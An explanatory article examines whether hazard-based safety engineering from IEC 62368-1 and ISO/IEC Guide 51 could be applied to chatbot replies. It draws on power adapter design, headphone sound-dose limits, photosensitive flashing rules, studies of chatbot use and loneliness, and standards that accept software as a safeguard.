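# Can hazard-based product safety engineering be extended to conversational AI outputs?

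## How hazard-based product safety works

Hazard-based safety engineering (HBSE) is a method of designing products so that they do not injure users or bystanders. An engineer looks for every source of energy in a product that could hurt someone, works out how that energy could reach a person, and puts a safeguard in between. The method underlies IEC 62368-1, the international safety standard for audio, video, information technology and communication equipment, such as laptops, televisions, routers and phone chargers. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition in 2010.

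Much of this equipment now gives people access to AI assistants, whose replies can also contribute to harm. IEC 62368-1 does not cover those replies, and no standards committee is known to have proposed that it should. The idea that the hazard-based method could be extended to them is therefore a hypothesis, and the evidence for and against it comes from related cases such as toys, headphones, AI benchmarks and medical chatbots.

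### The three-block model

Hazard-based safety engineering (HBSE) treats an injury as the result of energy passing from a source to a part of the body that cannot withstand that much of it. Engineers draw this as three boxes (energy source, transfer, body part) and call it the three-block model. Chen (2010), in *HBSE's Three Block Models*, a briefing for the testing company Underwriters Laboratories (UL), points out that nobody gets hurt unless the source is strong enough and the energy reaches a body part. A live conductor sealed inside a case has enough energy to injure someone, but the case keeps the energy from reaching them.

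The engineer can therefore prevent the injury either by weakening the source until it cannot hurt anyone or by blocking the transfer, for example with insulation. Chen explains that the same model applies to fire if combustible material takes the place of the body part. Electrical energy turns into heat, which ignites the material.

Ecma International, an industry association for computer and electronics standards, wrote the first standard to use the method. A set of slides on that standard, Ecma International's *Safety of Electronic Equipment*, lays out the work as a loop:

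1. Identify an energy source.
2. Decide whether it is hazardous. 
3. If it is, identify the means by which the energy could reach a body part.
4. Design a safeguard that prevents the transfer.
5. Measure or test how well the safeguard works. If it does not work well enough, improve it or add another, and test again.

For each safeguard, the engineer has to write down why it is there, what it does, how well it must perform, and which test will show that it performs that well.

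### Why it replaced rules drawn from past accidents

Le Fevre (2019), in *Do We Really Need a New Safety Standard?*, an article from the power supply maker Powerbox, calls older safety standards incident-based. Committees studied accidents, turned each bad experience into a prohibition, and prescribed a limited set of acceptable constructions for a particular type of product. This worked well enough until product types began to change quickly. A rule that describes an approved construction gives no guidance on one that nobody had thought of when the rule was written. Le Fevre's example is a power supply for data centre servers that is immersed in cooling liquid. The liquid does not burn and barely conducts electricity, so it forms part of the protection, but the older standards had no provision for it.

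Some of the old rules also had little evidence behind them. The standard for information technology equipment, IEC 60950-1, treated any accessible source of 240 volt-amperes or more as an energy hazard. The committee behind IEC 62368-1 could not establish the reason for this threshold. According to IEC's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2015), a technical report in which the committee explains its decisions, the figure may come from one manufacturer's specification for exposed metal bars in 1960s mainframe computers, which service staff might accidentally bridge with a metal part. The committee found no proven science behind the figure, judged it relatively arbitrary and difficult to apply consistently, and dropped it.

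The committee did not break completely with accident history. Glass that forms part of a product has to pass an impact test, but the committee kept an old exemption for glass below certain sizes. IEC concedes that it has no good rationale for the exemption, except that nobody knows of a serious accident. A purely hazard-based rule would have depended on how sharp the fragments are and who could touch them.

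Engineers at Hewlett-Packard first formalised HBSE, according to the trade magazine Electronic Design. Ecma then based its standard ECMA-287 on the same principles, publishing the first edition in 1999 and the second in December 2002. The introduction to the second edition, Ecma International's *Safety of electronic equipment* (2002), describes the problem Ecma faced. Personal computers that people had once connected only to printers were now in living rooms, connected to amplifiers and television sets, and their users were getting younger.

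IEC's own committees had the same problem. One covered office machines and data processing equipment, another covered household electronics, and more and more products belonged to both. In 2001 IEC merged the two into Technical Committee 108 (TC 108), and Ecma gave the new committee its final draft as a starting point, along with a list of unresolved issues.

IEC 62368-1 was a new standard that replaced IEC 60950-1 for information technology and IEC 60065 for audio and video, with 20 December 2020 as the changeover date in Europe and the United States. The committees merged, but Le Fevre rejects describing the standard itself as a merger, and Ecma rejects that description for ECMA-287 as well. TC 108 nevertheless states in IEC's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2025), the latest version of its explanatory report, that it did not intend any significant change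 to the safety philosophy of the older standards, and that its main aim was to simplify the problems that converging technologies had created. The fourth edition of the standard, IEC's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2023), keeps the structure of energy classes, safeguards and types of person. CENELEC (2024), the European committee for electrical standards, has adopted this edition and gave its national members until 15 February 2025 to do the same.

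### Energy source classes

The second step of the loop, deciding whether a source is hazardous, depends on a scale. IEC 62368-1 has three grades, which describe what the energy does to a body or to combustible material. Robinson (2023), who represents Australia on TC 108, summarises these effects in *Electronic equipment product safety introduction*. The table lists them alongside the direct current (DC) limits from Ecma International's ECMA-287 and Robinson's power limits for fire.

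| Class | Effect on the body | Effect on combustible material | Electric shock, DC | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perhaps detectable, not painful | Ignition not likely | ES1: up to 60 V, or up to 2 mA | PS1: below 15 W after 3 seconds |
| 2 | Likely to be painful, not an injury | Ignition possible, limited growth and spread | ES2: up to 120 V, or up to 25 mA | PS2: up to 100 W after 5 seconds |
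| 3 | Injury likely | Ignition likely, rapid growth and spread | ES3: above both ES2 limits | PS3: above PS2, or unclassified |

ES stands for electrical energy source and PS for power source. Similar scales cover moving parts, hot surfaces and radiation, and loud sound has separate limits.

Ecma International joins the voltage and current limits in the shock column with "or", so a source moves up a class only if it exceeds both. A shock depends on the current that passes through the body, and the body resists current. A low-voltage source cannot drive much current through skin, however much it can supply, and a source that can deliver only a tiny current does little harm even at high voltage.

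IEC takes these thresholds from published curves, based on research into what current does to people, that plot current against duration. For low-frequency alternating current (AC) flowing from hand to feet, the curves separate four zones. In the first, which ends at 0.5 milliamperes, a person may feel something but usually does not startle. In the second, muscles may contract involuntarily, usually without harmful effects. In the third, the contractions are strong, breathing becomes difficult and the person may be unable to let go. The fourth brings cardiac arrest, burns and a rising probability of ventricular fibrillation, the uncoordinated quivering of the heart that stops it from pumping. ES1 corresponds to the first zone and ES2 to the second, and ES3 starts at the third.

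The temperature limit for a hot surface depends on its material and on how long someone touches it. In Robinson's simplified table, metal touched for between one and ten seconds stays in class 1 up to 60 °C. The limit is 77 °C for plastic and 107 °C for wood, because they pass heat to the skin more slowly. If the contact lasts longer than a minute, the limit is 48 °C for all three materials. The same surface can therefore fall into different classes depending on how people handle it, so someone has to decide in advance what handling to expect.

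IEC explains that a manufacturer may declare a source to be class 3, the highest class, without measuring it, but then has to provide all the safeguards that class 3 requires.

### Safeguards

Robinson defines a safeguard as a physical part, system or instruction provided specifically to reduce the likelihood of pain, injury or fire. Safeguards fall into four families.

Equipment safeguards are part of the product and do not rely on the user knowing or doing anything. The basic safeguard, such as the insulation around a live wire, provides the initial protection. A supplementary safeguard protects the user if the basic one fails. Together, the two are called a double safeguard. A reinforced safeguard is a single barrier strong enough to count as both.

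Installation safeguards, such as an earth connection, a circuit breaker or a locked equipment room, are part of the building rather than the product. Personal safeguards are protective equipment such as gloves.

Behavioural safeguards depend on what a person does. An instructional safeguard is a warning or instruction that identifies a hazard and how to avoid it. A precautionary safeguard is the care a person has been trained to take, and a skill safeguard is a professional's expertise. According to Robinson, behavioural safeguards are meant to lower the risk that other safeguards leave.

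Some hazardous parts have to be accessible to work. Paper has to reach the blade that cuts it, and fingers may be able to reach it too. Robinson describes the compromise for class 3 moving parts of this kind. The danger must be obvious and not life-threatening, and the manufacturer must guard the part as far as practicable, warn about it, and put an emergency stop close by.

### Ordinary, instructed and skilled persons

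How many safeguards a source needs depends on who can get at it. IEC 62368-1 distinguishes three kinds of person.

An ordinary person is anyone without relevant training. The term includes bystanders and visitors as well as users, and the requirements for ordinary persons apply unless a clause specifies otherwise. Robinson advises assuming that such people differ widely in age, health, language and dexterity and cannot identify the hazards.

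An instructed person has learned from a skilled person how to recognise sources that cause pain and avoid touching them by accident, or works under a skilled person's supervision. A skilled person has the training or experience to recognise dangerous sources without help and to take protective action. In Germany, a person must meet certain legal requirements to count as instructed or skilled, and in Australia the work may require a licence.

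IEC summarises the number of safeguards that must stand between each person and each class of source:

| Person | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Instructed | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Skilled | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |

Instruction changes the number of safeguards only in the middle column, where it can replace a safeguard against pain. An instructed person still gets the same two safeguards against injury as a child. Only expertise reduces that number, and the requirement for skilled people has changed slightly. ECMA-287 required one safeguard for a skilled person facing class 3, while IEC's table has "0 or 1". These numbers are general rules, and individual clauses of the standard depart from them.

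The whole scheme in IEC 62368-1 rests on the assumption that a person will not intentionally create a situation that could cause pain or injury. The standard covers many predictable mistakes, such as blocked ventilation openings and paper jams, but it has no general method for misuse. IEC explains that misuse depends on what a person wants and how that person sees the equipment, and that the products in scope are too varied for any common prediction. The standard's committee encourages manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse that the requirements leave out and to add safeguards where needed.

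### A mains power adapter

The same part of a product can be in different classes for electric shock and fire. For example, a laptop adapter might take in 230 volts AC from the wall and supply 20 volts DC at up to 65 watts. The mains side is ES3 because it can drive a dangerous current through a body, and it is PS3 as a source of fire. The output is ES1 because it is well below 60 volts, so anyone may touch it. For fire, the output is PS2 because 65 watts lies between 15 and 100.

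Under normal conditions, an ordinary person holds the adapter's case, plugs in the laptop and pulls the plug out of the wall. Between that person and the mains there must be two safeguards, or one reinforced safeguard. In an adapter with no earth connection, these are typically layers of solid insulation, including the plastic case. Mains current could also reach the person through the output cable, so the transformer needs equally strong insulation between its mains side and its output side.

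A tester who follows ECMA-287 applies artificial fingers to every surface and opening to find out what a person can reach. The set includes a jointed adult finger, a rigid finger pressed with a force of 30 newtons, and two smaller fingers that represent children's. An ordinary person may touch the outer, supplementary safeguard but must not be able to reach the basic safeguard behind it. The case must also stay within temperature limits that depend on how people handle it. For plastic, the limits are 77 °C for a brief touch and 48 °C for a long hold.

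Under **abnormal conditions**, nothing has broken, but somebody is using the product in a way the manufacturer did not specify. The list in ECMA-287 includes covered ventilation openings, a wrongly set voltage selector and an overloaded output. For the adapter, the obvious cases are a cushion on top of it and a device that draws too much power. As before, the aim is that an ordinary person suffers neither pain nor injury. A circuit that cuts the power when the temperature rises could achieve this. IEC does allow a class 1 source to reach class 2 levels in some specific abnormal situations, but the product may then need a warning.

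The engineer then tests single fault conditions by breaking one component at a time and checking what happens. A single fault is now allowed to expose an ordinary person to pain but not to injury, so the output may rise above 60 volts but must stay within the ES2 limits.

A small circuit at the input illustrates the reasoning. Many adapters have a capacitor across the two mains conductors to suppress electrical interference. When somebody pulls out the plug, the capacitor may still be charged to the peak of the mains voltage, about 325 volts, and the bare metal pins of the plug lead straight to it. A resistor next to the capacitor drains the charge. The voltage *V* after a time *t* is

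*V* = 325 × e^(−*t*/*RC*),

where *R* is the resistance and *C* the capacitance. With a resistor of 2 megohms and a capacitor of 33 nanofarads, *RC* is 0.066 seconds, and the voltage drops below 60 volts in about 0.11 seconds. Few people could turn a plug round and touch its pins that fast.

Then the engineer disconnects the resistor to simulate its failure. The capacitor keeps its charge, so the engineer checks whether that charge could injure someone. ECMA-287 sets the ES2 limit for a charged capacitor at 41 nanofarads for 300 volts and 28 nanofarads for 400 volts, which suggests a limit of roughly 38 nanofarads at 325 volts. The 33-nanofarad capacitor is under that limit, so touching the pins would hurt but should not injure, and the design passes. A 100-nanofarad capacitor would be over the limit. Under IEC's reasoning, a part whose failure would put somebody at risk of injury may itself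 be a safeguard, so the designer would have to either choose a smaller capacitor or show that the resistor is reliable enough to count as a safeguard.

IEC accepts that breaking every part would take prohibitively long, so it expects engineers to choose which ones to break by examining the equipment and its circuit diagram. The quality of the test therefore depends on how well they anticipate what could go wrong.

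A skilled person, such as a repair technician, removes most of the adapter's safeguards when they remove its case. Under normal conditions this is acceptable, because the technician knows that the exposed parts carry mains voltage and can unplug the adapter or keep clear of them. Under abnormal conditions, components may also be hotter, but the technician's expertise should cover that hazard too.

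A single fault is harder to deal with because it can be hidden. Adapters of this kind usually contain another, much larger capacitor, which can hold a dangerous charge after the adapter is unplugged. If the part that should drain it has failed, the adapter looks dead but is still live. IEC gives two reasons for protecting even a skilled person: a class 3 source may not be obvious, and several may be present at once. Even an expert who gets a jolt from one part may reflexively jerk a hand into another. In such situations the standard may require a barrier solely to protect the person doing the repair.

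### The vocabulary of ISO/IEC Guide 51

IEC 62368-1 takes its general principles from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published jointly. Guide 51 is for committees that write safety requirements into any standard, and its scope extends well beyond electronics to other products, processes, services and systems.

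In hazard-based product safety, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Whether this includes psychological harm is disputed for toys. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

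In this vocabulary, safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. ISO/IEC says the public tends to misunderstand "safe" as meaning protected from all hazards, so it recommends avoiding the word where possible and calling a "safety helmet", for example, a "protective helmet". Committees should review the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes it affordable to reduce risk further.

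Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of children, older people and people with disabilities. A vulnerable consumer is someone at greater risk because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. IEC 62368-1 has no separate class for vulnerable consumers, though some of its tests, such as those with small artificial fingers, allow for children.

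When a risk is too high, Guide 51 prescribes an order for reducing it:

- First comes inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or lowers the risk by changing the product itself.
- Where that is not reasonably possible or not sufficient, guards and protective devices come next.
- Information for users comes last.

The order reflects experience of which measures fail. Safety built into the product is likely to keep working, while guards can break or people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. ISO/IEC adds that information must not be a substitute for safe design or guards. IEC translates the order into the terms of IEC 62368-1, where safe design means keeping all energy within class 1, guards correspond to equipment and installation safeguards, and information corresponds to behavioural and instructional safeguards. The adapter's designer would follow this order by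 first keeping the output at 20 volts, then considering insulation, and only then printing a warning on the case.

A measure that reduces one risk should not create another intolerable one, as a guard might if it trapped heat.

### Who assesses the risk

Someone has to identify the product's users, intended use and foreseeable misuse, list the hazards, estimate the risk from each, and keep reducing it until it is tolerable. Clause 6.1 of Guide 51 treats who should do this as the critical issue for a committee drafting a standard, and offers two options.

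The committee writing a safety standard can assess specific, known hazards itself and write the results into the standard as requirements. ISO/IEC gives the example of a product-specific standard that manufacturers use to show that they comply with regulations. Or the committee can leave the assessment to the standard's readers, typically manufacturers, who then have to find and evaluate the hazards of their own products, as with ISO 12100 for machinery and ISO 14971 for medical devices.

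With the first option, a manufacturer can tell whether its product complies by measuring a voltage and comparing it with a limit, and a laboratory can check the result. But the committee must know the hazards in advance and understand them well enough to set a number. The second option can deal with hazards that no committee has foreseen, but it relies on the manufacturer's judgement about its own product.

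IEC 62368-1 is mostly of the first kind. TC 108 has already decided how much current is painful and how many barriers a child needs, and the manufacturer must classify the energy sources in its design and show that the safeguards work. The main exception is foreseeable misuse that the requirements do not cover, which the committee leaves to the manufacturer. Guide 51 warns committees of both kinds that a record of few or no accidents does not necessarily mean the risk is low.

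### How a chatbot's output differs from a component

A laboratory can test a few samples of an adapter and draw conclusions about the rest, because every unit has the same insulation, whoever is holding it. A chatbot, by contrast, composes each answer afresh, usually with an element of chance, so the same question may get an acceptable answer one time and a harmful one the next. The reply also depends on the user's words, often including everything earlier in the conversation. In the three-block model, this means the person at risk helps to produce the energy source, and may do so on purpose, which IEC 62368-1 assumes people will not do. The standard also provides no ready-made way to test the software that produces the reply, since it excludes functional safety, meaning safety that relies on a control system working correctly. The company that runs the chatbot can also change the model at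 any time without the user installing anything, so a week-old test report may describe a system no longer in use.

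## Limits on loud sound and flashing images

IEC 62368-1 limits how loudly a phone may play music through headphones. Guidelines for television and websites limit how fast images may flash. These limits apply to what people hear and see, so they are the closest thing in product safety to a limit on speech.

### Loud music as an energy source

Clause 10.6 of IEC 62368-1 classifies a personal music player as an acoustic energy source. In the three-block model, the headphones transfer the sound and the ear is the body part. The current European text of the clause defines a personal music player as a portable device that plays audio or video through headphones and is small enough to use while walking around. Mobile phones count only while playing music or video. The clause exempts hearing aids and professional equipment.

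The rules followed a 2008 report by an EU scientific committee on the risk that music players and phones pose to hearing. Remy and Lund (2023), in *Sound pressure requirements for PMP´s*, a set of slides on the history of the rules, explain that the European standards committee began with limits on loudness alone. It measured loudness in A-weighted decibels, or dB(A), which account for the ear's different sensitivity to high and low notes. A player that reached no more than 85 dB(A) was in class RS1 and needed no safeguards. Between 85 and 100 dB(A) it was in RS2, and the listener had to see a warning and accept the risk. Anything louder was in RS3, which the committee did not allow.

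To classify a player, a tester turns the volume to maximum, plays a standard noise signal and averages the level over 30 seconds. IEC now accepts that limits of this kind produced many false warnings and missed many real risks. A volume setting that produces 85 decibels from the test signal might produce only 65 from a quiet song, but the player could still warn the listener. According to Canadian Audiologist, the test missed real risks because studios increasingly compressed recorded music, bringing its quiet parts closer to the loud ones. A player could pass the 100-decibel test and still expose people to more than 85 decibels in ordinary use.

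### How a player adds up a week of sound

The newer method measures the total sound a person receives rather than the loudness at one moment. The player squares the sound pressure and adds it up over time. IEC calls the result the calculated sound dose, a rolling one-week estimate expressed as a percentage of the maximum regarded as safe. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, uses the same measure. ITU (2019) puts the full dose at 1.6 pascal-squared hours, equivalent to 40 hours at 80 dB(A), because 80 decibels is a pressure of 0.2 pascals and 0.2² × 40 = 1.6.

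For *t* hours at a level of *L* decibels, the dose as a percentage is

*D* = 100 × (*t*/40) × 10^((*L* − 80)/10).

Every 3 decibels doubles the energy and so halves the time a person can listen. The full dose takes 20 hours at 83 decibels, 10 hours at 86 and 5 hours at 89. One listener's week might look like this:

| Activity | Level, dB(A) | Hours in the week | Hours that would use up the full dose | Share of the dose |
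|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 74 | 12 | 160 | 7.5% |
| Commuting | 83 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Exercising | 89 | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| Total | | 25 | | 117.5% |

Three hours of loud music in the gym add eight times as much to the weekly sound dose as twelve hours of quiet music at work. If the gym sessions come at the end of the week, the listener passes 100% of the weekly limit after a little over two hours in the gym.

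A 2018 draft of the European text of IEC's clause requires the player to warn of the risk of hearing damage at 100% of the weekly dose, and again at every further 100%, and to ask the listener to acknowledge each warning. If the listener does not respond, the player must lower the sound to the RS1 level, which is now 80 decibels. It must also keep the average over any three minutes at or below 100 dB(A), because a warning based on a whole week's listening may come long after the loud music that caused it. At 100 decibels, a listener would use up the weekly dose in 24 minutes.

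Under the draft, a volume control does not count as a safeguard. But the listener can still acknowledge every warning and keep listening. Much of the protection therefore depends on behaviour, which Guide 51 ranks last. The player also cannot measure the sound its owner hears at concerts or at work, and the draft requires the manufacturer to point this out.

The dose calculation relies on a simplification. ITU's *Guidelines for safe listening devices/systems* (2018) set one limit for adults and another for children, both using the equal energy principle, which holds that the same amount of sound energy does the same damage however it is spread over time. ITU calls this an assumption, but the committees found it good enough for setting limits. According to Remy and Lund, the dose method has been an alternative to the loudness limits in IEC's standard since 2018 and is the preferred method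 in the European version.

### The Pokémon broadcast and limits on flashing

In 1997, a Japanese television episode of the cartoon Pokémon included a sequence that alternated between red and blue 12 times a second. After watching it, 685 children sought medical attention, according to *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, a review of the rules that broadcasters and web designers now follow. Photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing lights or certain patterns can trigger seizures, affects about one person in 4,000.

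The main international guideline for television is ITU's *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023), which ITU first issued in 2005. It defines a flash as a pair of opposing changes in brightness, such as from dark to light and back. A sequence of flashes is unacceptable if it meets all of these conditions:

- **Rate:** there are more than three flashes in any one second.
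- **Area:** the flashes together cover more than 25% of the screen.
- **Contrast:** the light and dark images differ by at least 20 candelas per square metre, which is a tenth of the brightness of full white on a standard television.

The contrast rule changes for very bright pictures, where the eye is less sensitive to a fixed difference in brightness. If the darker image is at 160 candelas per square metre or more, ITU divides the difference between the two brightness levels by their sum, and treats the flash as potentially harmful if the result exceeds 1/17. Both rules give the same threshold at 160, since (180 − 160)/(180 + 160) = 1/17. Changes to or from a saturated red are potentially harmful at any brightness. The Pokémon sequence involved red and flashed at about four times the permitted rate.

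ITU also warns against bold stripes. Some administrations limit patterns to five pairs of light and dark stripes when they fill more than 40% of the screen, or more than 25% if the stripes move or flash.

The World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) also set a limit of three flashes a second. Web designers do not know how large a reader's screen is, so WCAG measures the flashing area by how large it looks to the viewer. In a discussion at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, standards drafters quote the area threshold as 0.006 steradians, or a quarter of any 10-degree field of view at a typical viewing distance.

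These rules apply to content. ISO's own standard on seizures, ISO 9241-391 (ISO, 2016), explicitly applies to images regardless of the device that displays them. A standards body can therefore regulate what a screen shows as well as the screen itself.

The limits also protect everyone, without asking viewers whether they are photosensitive. Many photosensitive people would not know that they are, so a warning at the start of a programme would mean little to them. Display Daily, a trade publication, reports an expert's estimate that over 60% of photosensitive people have their first seizure while watching television.

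ITU accepts that some risk remains. Stricter limits would protect a few extremely sensitive viewers but spoil the picture for everyone else, so it suggests that those viewers use filters in or in front of their screens.

### Why committees could set these limits

The harmful property in both cases is physical, and an instrument can measure it without interpreting the content. A music player can measure sound exposure the same way for a lullaby and a march, because the same sound energy uses up the same share of the allowed dose. Software can check a cartoon for flashing without analyzing the plot.

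Researchers also know enough about the relation between dose and response to choose a limit. Gaps remain, however. According to the ITU, nobody knows the cumulative risk from repeated flashing sequences, and flashing for more than five seconds might be risky even within the limits. A committee that wanted to regulate speech could therefore work without a perfect dose-response curve, as long as it could measure something that reliably rises with the harm.

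The physical properties of speech do not meet that requirement. A voice assistant can give dangerous medical advice at 50 decibels, and a harmful sentence may contain as many letters as a harmless one. Like a flashing image, a single bad reply could quickly set off a crisis in someone who does not know they are vulnerable. But to detect that reply, a safeguard would have to interpret the words and often the user's situation.

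Slower harms, such as loneliness or dependence on a chatbot, look more like the harm from noise exposure. The most obvious measure of dose is cumulative hours of use, which a phone can record without access to the conversation's content. However, it is unclear whether the harm rises with the hours.

### Hours of chatbot use and wellbeing

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials to measure time spent with a chatbot. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Average use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day, with a mean of 5.3. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, socialised less and were more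 emotionally dependent on it, after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

This resembles a dose-response relation, but participants chose how long to talk, and those who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Minutes of use are an incomplete measure of exposure because the type of conversation mattered too. With time held constant, people assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

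Surveys have the same problem with cause and effect. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. But people who are already unwell may turn to AI for help. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, another American survey, found that people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 71% higher odds of using AI for mental health support. *Beyond Frequency* found no association between how often Chinese university students used AI and their depressive symptoms after adjusting for other factors. But students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for companionship had slightly more.

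*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about cause. In its experiment, 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, were randomly assigned to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment ended. The two-week group also met more people in person. The experiment found no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), but an analysis that corrected for this gave similar results.

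Daily time spent with AI made no difference to the effect of stopping on loneliness (β = 0.002, *p* = 0.97). If hours were the right dose, the heaviest users should have benefited most. People who had held their accounts for longer benefited more, which could mean that the effect builds up over months, as hearing damage does, but a cumulative dose should also depend on hours per day. Participants estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates could have hidden a weak relation.

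In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. Those who remained more involved with chatbots had lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The associations were small. The researchers measured how much chatbots had become part of people's everyday lives, not hours of use, and did not assign anyone to use them more or less.

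Short daily conversations may have little effect on loneliness. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least ten minutes on most days for three weeks talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The researchers found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between the two groups.

A chatbot's behaviour could also be treated as a dose. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 people had a single conversation. Four weeks of use brought no discernible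 benefit to psychological or social health. Making the model warmer increased people's attachment up to a moderate level of warmth, beyond which attachment fell.

A limit on warmth would therefore be harder to set than a limit on sound, where more energy always means a larger dose. It would also be harder to enforce. Kirk and colleagues compared the warmth of 100 existing models by having another language model score the replies against a written description, so the measurement depended on interpreting the content.

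A limit on hours would be easy to enforce but would make the same two errors as the old loudness limits. It could warn a programmer who has worked safely with a chatbot all day and miss a ten-minute conversation that encourages someone to harm themselves. Some laws already require companion chatbots to remind users to take breaks. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI with others who did not. The two groups differed in how often they used chatbots and in how their use had changed over time, but not significantly in session length, the focus of current legislation on companion chatbots.

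## Whether software can count as a safeguard

A filter that stops a harmful chatbot reply from reaching the user is software. A standards committee would have to accept software as a safeguard before the filter could serve the same purpose as insulation in a power adapter.

### Why TC 108 left functional safety out

TC 108 excluded functional safety from IEC 62368-1. Functional safety would include a program that switches off an overheating boiler. The committee refers engineers instead to IEC 61508, a general series of standards for electronic and programmable safety systems. In the 2025 edition of the committee's explanatory report, IEC explains that IEC 62368-1 covers computers, some of which control safety systems, so requirements for functional safety would have to extend to computer processes and software.

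One office computer might play training videos while an identical one shuts down a chemical process in an emergency. If TC 108 covered functional safety, it would have to write rules for the second computer's programs as well as for the type of case and power supply used in both. This argument concerns how much one committee should take on and does not settle whether software can protect people.

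TC 108 already depends on software in at least one place. A phone needs a program to add up a week of sound exposure and then turn down the music. A laboratory can test the program without reading its code by playing a known noise and checking whether the warning appears at the right dose.

No public record shows TC 108 discussing AI. *IEC TC 108 Safety of electronic equipment within the field of audio/video*, the Bureau of Indian Standards' list of the committee's groups and projects from late 2024, includes work on touch current, factory testing and power transfer over data cables, but nothing on AI or functional safety. A 2025 proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, is also about power transfer. The Swiss committee that follows TC 108 handled 47 documents in 2025, and its annual report, Electrosuisse's *Jahresbericht 2025 TK 108* (2026), does not mention AI. But the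 report names only two of the publications, so the subject may have come up in private.

Two neighbouring committees have gone slightly further, though neither committee's plan mentions conversation. IEC (2026), a business plan for TC 72 (automatic electrical controls), lists AI requirements related to product safety as something to consider, with no deadline. IEC (2025), the plan for TC 61 (household appliances), says the industry needs standards to manage the risks of new technologies, including AI.

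### Standards that accept software as protection

TC 72's main standard, IEC 60730, already treats some software as protection. Its Annex H has three classes of control software, which the chipmaker Microchip summarises in Microchip's *Software Classes*:

- **Class A:** the product does not rely on the software for safety.
- **Class B:** the software prevents a hazard when something other than software has failed.
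- **Class C:** the software prevents a hazard without any other protective device.

In IEC 62368-1 terms, Class B resembles a supplementary safeguard and Class C a reinforced one. A chatbot filter fits neither class neatly. It usually backs up a model whose training already makes harmful replies rarer, so, unlike Class C software, it is not the only protection. But Class B assumes that the original fault lies outside the software, and the failure a filter has to catch comes from the model, which is itself software.

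The testing company Intertek (2026) explains that Annex H applies when a product relies on electronic controls to protect people from fire, electric shock, injury or special hazards such as explosion. The controls are meant to detect a dangerous condition, respond correctly and bring the product to a safe state when necessary, but they leave the hazard in place.

UL, which now also certifies AI products, accepts software in the safety circuits of generator sets under its standard UL 2200. The manufacturer must identify the microprocessor model and software version, and the software must meet a recognised functional safety standard. One option is the software part of IEC 61508, at the lowest safety integrity level or higher. Intertek (2026) considers it a problem to use that part alone, and warns that products can easily fail dangerously when engineers depart from a structured functional safety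 evaluation. Even correct software gives little protection if the rest of the system doesn't support it, for example if a temperature sensor is broken or an app displays a chatbot's reply before an accurate filter has finished checking it.

The version requirement would be awkward for chatbots. If a certificate covered one version of a model and its filter, the company would need a way to decide which updates require a new assessment.

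### A fan tray that depends on a microcontroller

Haiwen Lu and co-authors propose bringing software safeguards into HBSE in *Developing the Dynamic Hazard-Based Safety Engineering by Introducing the Control-Oriented Model* (In Compliance Magazine, 2025), a reprint of a 2024 conference paper. Their example is a large network switch cooled by a tray of fans.

To test the switch under IEC 62368-1, an engineer locks one fan at a time. The other fans keep turning, so cooling hardly suffers. But a different fault can start a more dangerous sequence:

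1. One fan develops an internal short circuit, which also shorts the power line that all the fans share.
2. A protective circuit cuts the power to the whole tray, and every fan stops.
3. The switch heats up rapidly.
4. A microcontroller on the tray reports the problem to the main processor.
5. The processor orders the power supply to shut down before anything catches fire.

The protective circuit in the second step causes the overheating by working as designed. Preventing a fire then depends on the microcontroller, the processor and their software. Lu and co-authors point out that IEC 62368-1 gives engineers no way to judge whether this kind of control is reliable enough.

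The proposed solution, dynamic HBSE, adds a feedback path to the three-block model. A sensor measures the state of the energy source, a controller compares the measurement with a limit, and a switch or other device then weakens the source or interrupts the transfer. This control loop is an additional safeguard, and all the existing ones remain available.

A chatbot filter has a similar loop. It scores the reply as the model produces it and stops the reply if the score exceeds a threshold. But the filter has to estimate the hazard from the words, whereas a temperature sensor measures it directly.

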